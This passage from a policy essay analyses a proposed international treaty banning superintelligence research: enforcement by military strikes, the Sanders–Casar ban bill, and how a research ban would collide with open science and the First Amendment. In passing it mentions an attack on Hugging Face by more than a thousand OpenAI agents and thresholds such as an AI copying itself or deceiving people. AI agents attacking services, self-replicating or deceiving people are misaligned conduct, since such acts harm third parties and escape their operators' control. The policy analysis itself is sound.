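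A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They say the threat of attack deters better when it is stated openly.

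All of these precedents involved equipment or buildings. A data centre is a similar target, but a few researchers with laptops are not, and Article XII lists military measures only against hardware and facilities. The threat of force is therefore much more useful for enforcing the limits on chips than for enforcing the research ban.

The nuclear record is also a weaker precedent than it first appears, because the non-proliferation system could survive a failure. The book's website says humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing nuclear proliferation for eighty years, but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. If the book is right about superintelligence, one such failure would kill everyone. An AI treaty would therefore have to work better than the nuclear one, possibly for decades, against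 an activity that is harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent covert projects. They add that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Some people may fear the strikes that would enforce the ban more than they fear the AI. Members of the agreement would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but countries outside it would not, and some possible targets have nuclear weapons. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence means extinction will accept a high risk of war to prevent it, but a person who thinks any one suspected project has a tiny chance of succeeding could reasonably judge that bombing it is more dangerous than leaving it alone, especially if the evidence comes from a single informant.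 If Anyone Builds It accepts that enforcement might lead to war and argues that saving the human race would justify it, but this answers the objection only for readers who already share the book's estimate of the danger.

### Political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. They outlined four undated stages that could lead to it, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In the first, the United States and China would make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. In the second, they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training, chips and research only in the third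 stage, and the full agreement would take effect in the fourth. AI methods would keep improving during a slow start, so the chip limits would offer less protection by the time they applied.

In early September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, citing an attack on Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents, as reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until the department had staff and clear rules. That threshold is ten times the treaty's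 cap, and the pause could end much sooner than the halt proposed in the book.

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally. But Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules. President Donald Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight.

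The bill covers research by AI systems, which Article IX of the treaty leaves out. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the first on its list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. But this provision does not itself prohibit people from inventing or publishing better training methods, which is the work that Yudkowsky and Soares most want to stop.

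In November, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, noting that its sponsors had said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also objected that the bill counts as a precursor anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it would make reckless violations crimes as well as deliberate ones. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, gives the maximum sentence as 20 years in prison.

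The ban's wording supports the criticism. METR's estimate makes it plausible that leading models "greatly accelerate" research, although Schlangen acknowledges that people could debate whether a doubling is enough. The ban includes possession, so it might also apply to people who had downloaded a capable enough model. Supporters of a halt may welcome a law that covers the best current models, but such a law would go further than the MIRI agreement, which lets people keep using the models they already have.

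Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. The day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. Casar then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Such a law could fill the largest gap in Article IX and would be politically easier than a ban on human research. It would still need a workable definition. When asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

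Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that British lawmakers have their own bill to ban superintelligence. Neither British nor American law could bind China, whose consent the MIRI agreement needs from the start. But the American bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow if the US and China can agree.

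## What the ban would mean for open science and free speech

Machine learning advances largely in public. Researchers post papers and code that anyone can use, and universities teach the methods. Under Article VIII, member states could not fund, teach or publish Banned Research. The harm to science would depend on where officials drew the boundary of Banned Research and, in the United States, on what the courts would let them forbid.

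### Who would have to stop

The leading AI companies would give up the most. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but not continue frontier research. He informally guesses that total effort on such research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, an estimate he calls speculative.

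Among academics, the ban would most affect those who study efficient training, since their work aims to get more out of less compute. A university group could have developed many of the past innovations that Barnett studied. Scher lists "rogue academics" among the likely violators, though he expects them to make progress slowly, or through a new approach to AI, if at all. Academics doing Controlled Research could continue, but Scher suggests they might have to register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. Even if reviewers approved nearly everything, this would be a big change for a field used to posting results as soon as they are ready.

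Chip designers would face a simpler rule, because both treaty texts restrict any faster or more efficient AI chip, however small the gain. The rule would also be easier to enforce, because designers depend on a few software companies and a few factories, and Scher proposes that inspectors work with these companies and factories. Most chip research is already commercially secret, so the public would lose better chips more than open science.

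Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, could still release models trained below the cap. They would lose access to better training methods and to new ways of pooling scattered machines for a large run. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter defending open-weight models and opposing "sweeping restrictions" on development techniques. The letter is about distillation and does not discuss the treaty. Under both treaty texts, developers could keep distilling models by known methods within the training caps, but a much better method could count as Restricted Research.

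### Where the boundary would fall

Three invented examples show how the two texts differ. "Restricted" in this table means either Controlled or Banned.

| Research | Draft treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A faster optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters), which saves 10% of training compute | Restricted | Probably permitted |
| An interpretability result that also shows how to train models with half the compute | Restricted | Unclear, because it depends on whether halving is "dramatic" |
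| A medical model that needs a new architecture | Restricted if the architecture would also improve frontier models | Permitted unless it advances general capabilities |

The optimiser may be harder to classify than it looks, because its inventor may not know how much compute it saves. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of some methods grows with the size of the model, so a method that saves 10% in a small experiment could save far more in a frontier model. The inventor could find out only by running a bigger experiment, which the MIRI agreement's list of approved methods might rule out.

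Neither text exempts safety research, so an interpretability researcher might publish a finding about a model's internals but withhold the training method. A skilled reader might still work out the method from the finding.

The medical model is the hardest to classify in advance. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, and a reviewer at the time could reasonably have called it an application-specific design, but the transformer later became the basis of general-purpose chatbots. If the medical system used something other than machine learning, the draft treaty would restrict the research automatically.

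The notes to the MIRI agreement add to the confusion by describing a broader ban than the article does. The article covers only large improvements in training, but in the notes Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. They also include better algorithms for inference, which the article does not mention.

The drafters know that Article VIII is unfinished. When they presented the agreement online, a reader summarised the article as a committee that decides what counts as research on artificial general intelligence (AI at human level across all cognitive tasks) and bans it. The reader had no better idea but offered some rough tests, such as banning any system that still worked well when other researchers copied it into a different field. One of the drafters replied that the team did not have good answers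 about the article's details and might spend a couple of months on them. Scher's paper of June 2026 is about verification and leaves open which research to restrict.

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a lawyer favours limits on things that inspectors can measure, as in nuclear agreements, which use thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. If a law instead bans "AI that could cause human extinction", nobody can prove a violation until it is too late. Companies would also have their lawyers look for gaps, and would treat fines as a business cost. The lawyer was replying to a 2024 forum post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, which raised the question of whether a vague definition would be a problem, since courts apply vague laws all the time. The lawyer answered that society can survive a court mistaking manslaughter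 for murder, but not a comparable mistake about AI that could end civilisation.

The treaty's caps on training and chips already follow this advice, but Article VIII does not. The MIRI agreement is more vulnerable than the draft treaty because it defines restricted research partly by whether it leads towards superintelligence. The draft treaty restricts any improvement at all, which gives researchers more certainty but is much harsher. A limit on the percentage of compute saved would be more precise, but nobody can measure the saving until the research is done. The lawyer's examples of thresholds, such as a system's ability to copy itself or to deceive people systematically, apply to finished systems, so a researcher could not use them to judge whether a paper was legal.

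### What the precedents show

The best-known precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about producing atomic weapons and fissile material secret by default, or "born secret", unless a government commission released it. This included anything that private scientists discovered themselves. Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop, but it is still in force. It shows that a democracy can keep a secrecy rule for private research in place for decades.

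Secrecy about new results can also work. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers before the United States had a bomb project. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

That secret was a single new measurement that few people knew. Most bomb designs also began in government laboratories. The main methods of machine learning, by contrast, are already public, and Scher and colleagues count about 4.8 million people who have taken one popular online course in the subject. A ban could hold back future discoveries but could not take away what these people already know. The basic physics of nuclear weapons had also been public since before the war, but the scarcity of uranium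 and plutonium helped nuclear secrecy work. Someone who learns of a better way to train AI may already own a computer that can try it.

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) tested the born-secret rule. A federal district court barred a magazine from printing a planned article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing much the same information. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this left the constitutional question unresolved. The case shows that a judge may stop a dangerous publication, but that stopping one publisher achieves little once others have the information.

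Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can order patent applicants not to publish or even use their own inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. The system works because inventors bring their ideas to a government office before the public sees them. AI researchers who post their papers online don't submit them to any such office first, so a research ban would have to create one.

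Cryptography is the closest parallel to AI because both consist of mathematics and software that academics and companies develop outside government. Until 1996 the United States classified encryption as a military item and required a licence to export it. Scher and colleagues cite these controls as a precedent for containing research, but the controls also led to a lawsuit that makes their proposal harder to defend.

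Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for the source code, the version that people write and read, and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. An appeals panel agreed that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein publish. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

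Scher and colleagues also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. This is good evidence that scientists will accept limits when they fear their own work. But the biologists chose the limits themselves and ruled out only particular experiments, and the field as a whole continued. Article VIII would be compulsory, and it mainly targets progress in AI capabilities.

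### Free speech in American law

A treaty cannot override the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher have examined how the amendment would apply to classifying AI research. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, MIRI calls their study a starting point, because the subject is outside its governance team's expertise.

Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on publishing AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government action that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the test of whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They note that in the hydrogen bomb case the government could point to a weapon that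 everyone knew worked, whereas in September 2025 nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

The incidents of summer 2026 would give government lawyers more evidence to show a judge, but they would still have to connect the damage to a particular publication. That is difficult when the ban is partly meant to stop many small improvements from adding up. A paper describing a sudden breakthrough might meet the test, but a paper that saves 5% of training compute almost certainly would not, even if a hundred such papers together would defeat the cap on chips. Prosecuting researchers after they publish a training method could also confirm to everyone that it works, and Mark and Scher point out that trials over secrets can force the government to reveal more of them.

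A licensing system would be easier to defend. According to Mark and Scher, courts can accept one that has clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, and that requires the government to justify each refusal. They are discussing licences to release models, however, and licences to publish papers would face more resistance. Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" are also not clear standards. The Supreme Court did uphold a ban on teaching in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), but the students there belonged to designated terrorist groups, whereas anyone can attend a lecture course on neural networks.

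The law gives the government more room to restrict trained models than training algorithms. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights (the bulk of its parameters). Rozenshtein also argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine, since even a skilled engineer cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them. On this view, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop its staff from explaining how they trained it, though for a research ban, stopping the explanation is often more important.

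How the law should treat open model weights is not settled. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the US Commerce Department exempted open-weight models from its export rule for model weights because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed the risks. The department moved to withdraw the rule in May 2025. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness in AI is not all or nothing, and that the law should treat its components separately.

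Other parts of the ban would raise fewer free-speech problems. A government can decline to pay for research without forbidding anyone to publish it, although a ban on private funding would be harder to justify. It can also limit large experiments by regulating chips, which are not speech. US export law already requires a licence to share some controlled technology with foreigners, even inside the country, but Bernstein's case shows that applying export rules to an academic paper may fail in court. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding. In the United States, publication would be the hardest thing to restrict, though funding would be among the easiest.

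AI systems that do research complicate this further. Scher observes that monitoring machines closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text a person produces with an AI model as that person's speech, so someone who published a training method found by AI would probably have the same protection as if they had invented it.

Even if the ban is constitutional, it might be too slow. Mark and Scher conclude that no US agency has the power to classify AI research, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. A major new regulation can then take about eight months to get through two White House reviews and a period of public comment. Congress would need to exempt the research rules from this process so that they could keep up with emergency changes by the treaty's Director-General. The exemption would also remove a chance for scientists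 to object.

### Secrecy and power

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, calls its proposals "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and warns that fear of extinction will concentrate power in governments and established companies. The review describes the proposal as a complete ban on AI research, which is much broader than the MIRI agreement. But the review's point about established companies applies to both treaty texts. Firms that had already trained models above the cap could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not train a model of the same size or publish a better method for catching up. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage, since anyone could still run existing ones.

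Matthew Petti (2026), also writing in Reason, objects that a ban on uncontrolled research would prevent people from understanding AI and from having the technology to defend themselves against its harmful uses. Under Article VIII, officials and approved researchers would see results that outside scientists could not check, so the public would have to trust officials who said a method was too dangerous to publish.

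Secrecy could also make the ban harder to enforce. Scher notes that some people who defy it may publish their results for ideological reasons, and that inspectors could find them by reading public research, as nuclear inspectors already do. The more governments suppress publication, the less inspectors will learn this way.

People who want to slow AI down disagree about what a research ban would do to safety work. One critic of the MIRI agreement argued online that it would greatly slow alignment research, which benefits from using capable models as research assistants and as subjects for experiments. The critic would let researchers study the most capable models they can handle at minimal risk. A defender of the agreement replied that safety researchers who needed more compute could ask the international body for it. This might work for a government laboratory with a clear proposal, but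 it would be less help to a student with an unusual idea. Permission to use more chips also would not by itself allow researchers to use a restricted method.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want the ban to be as narrow as possible. They hope it will do negligible damage outside AI but concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". In its 2026 summary, MIRI describes the restrictions as covering only "certain sensitive areas". Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could misuse powers meant for monitoring training and tracking researchers. This is a serious concern where governments already censor scientists, because the international agreement would oblige them to do so in one more field.

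Their main reply is that an unchecked race would concentrate power far more than a ban would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to prepare for that.

This reply is most persuasive to readers who think superintelligence is possible and controllable. Readers who accept the book's claim that it would kill everyone already have a stronger reason to support a ban. Those who doubt that anyone can build it have no reason to fear that it will concentrate power, so they would compare the ban with today's AI industry, where thousands of people outside the leading companies can still read the research and build on it.

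Scher and colleagues suggest that shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse. Article VIII lets researchers ask which research is banned but gives them no right to appeal the answer.
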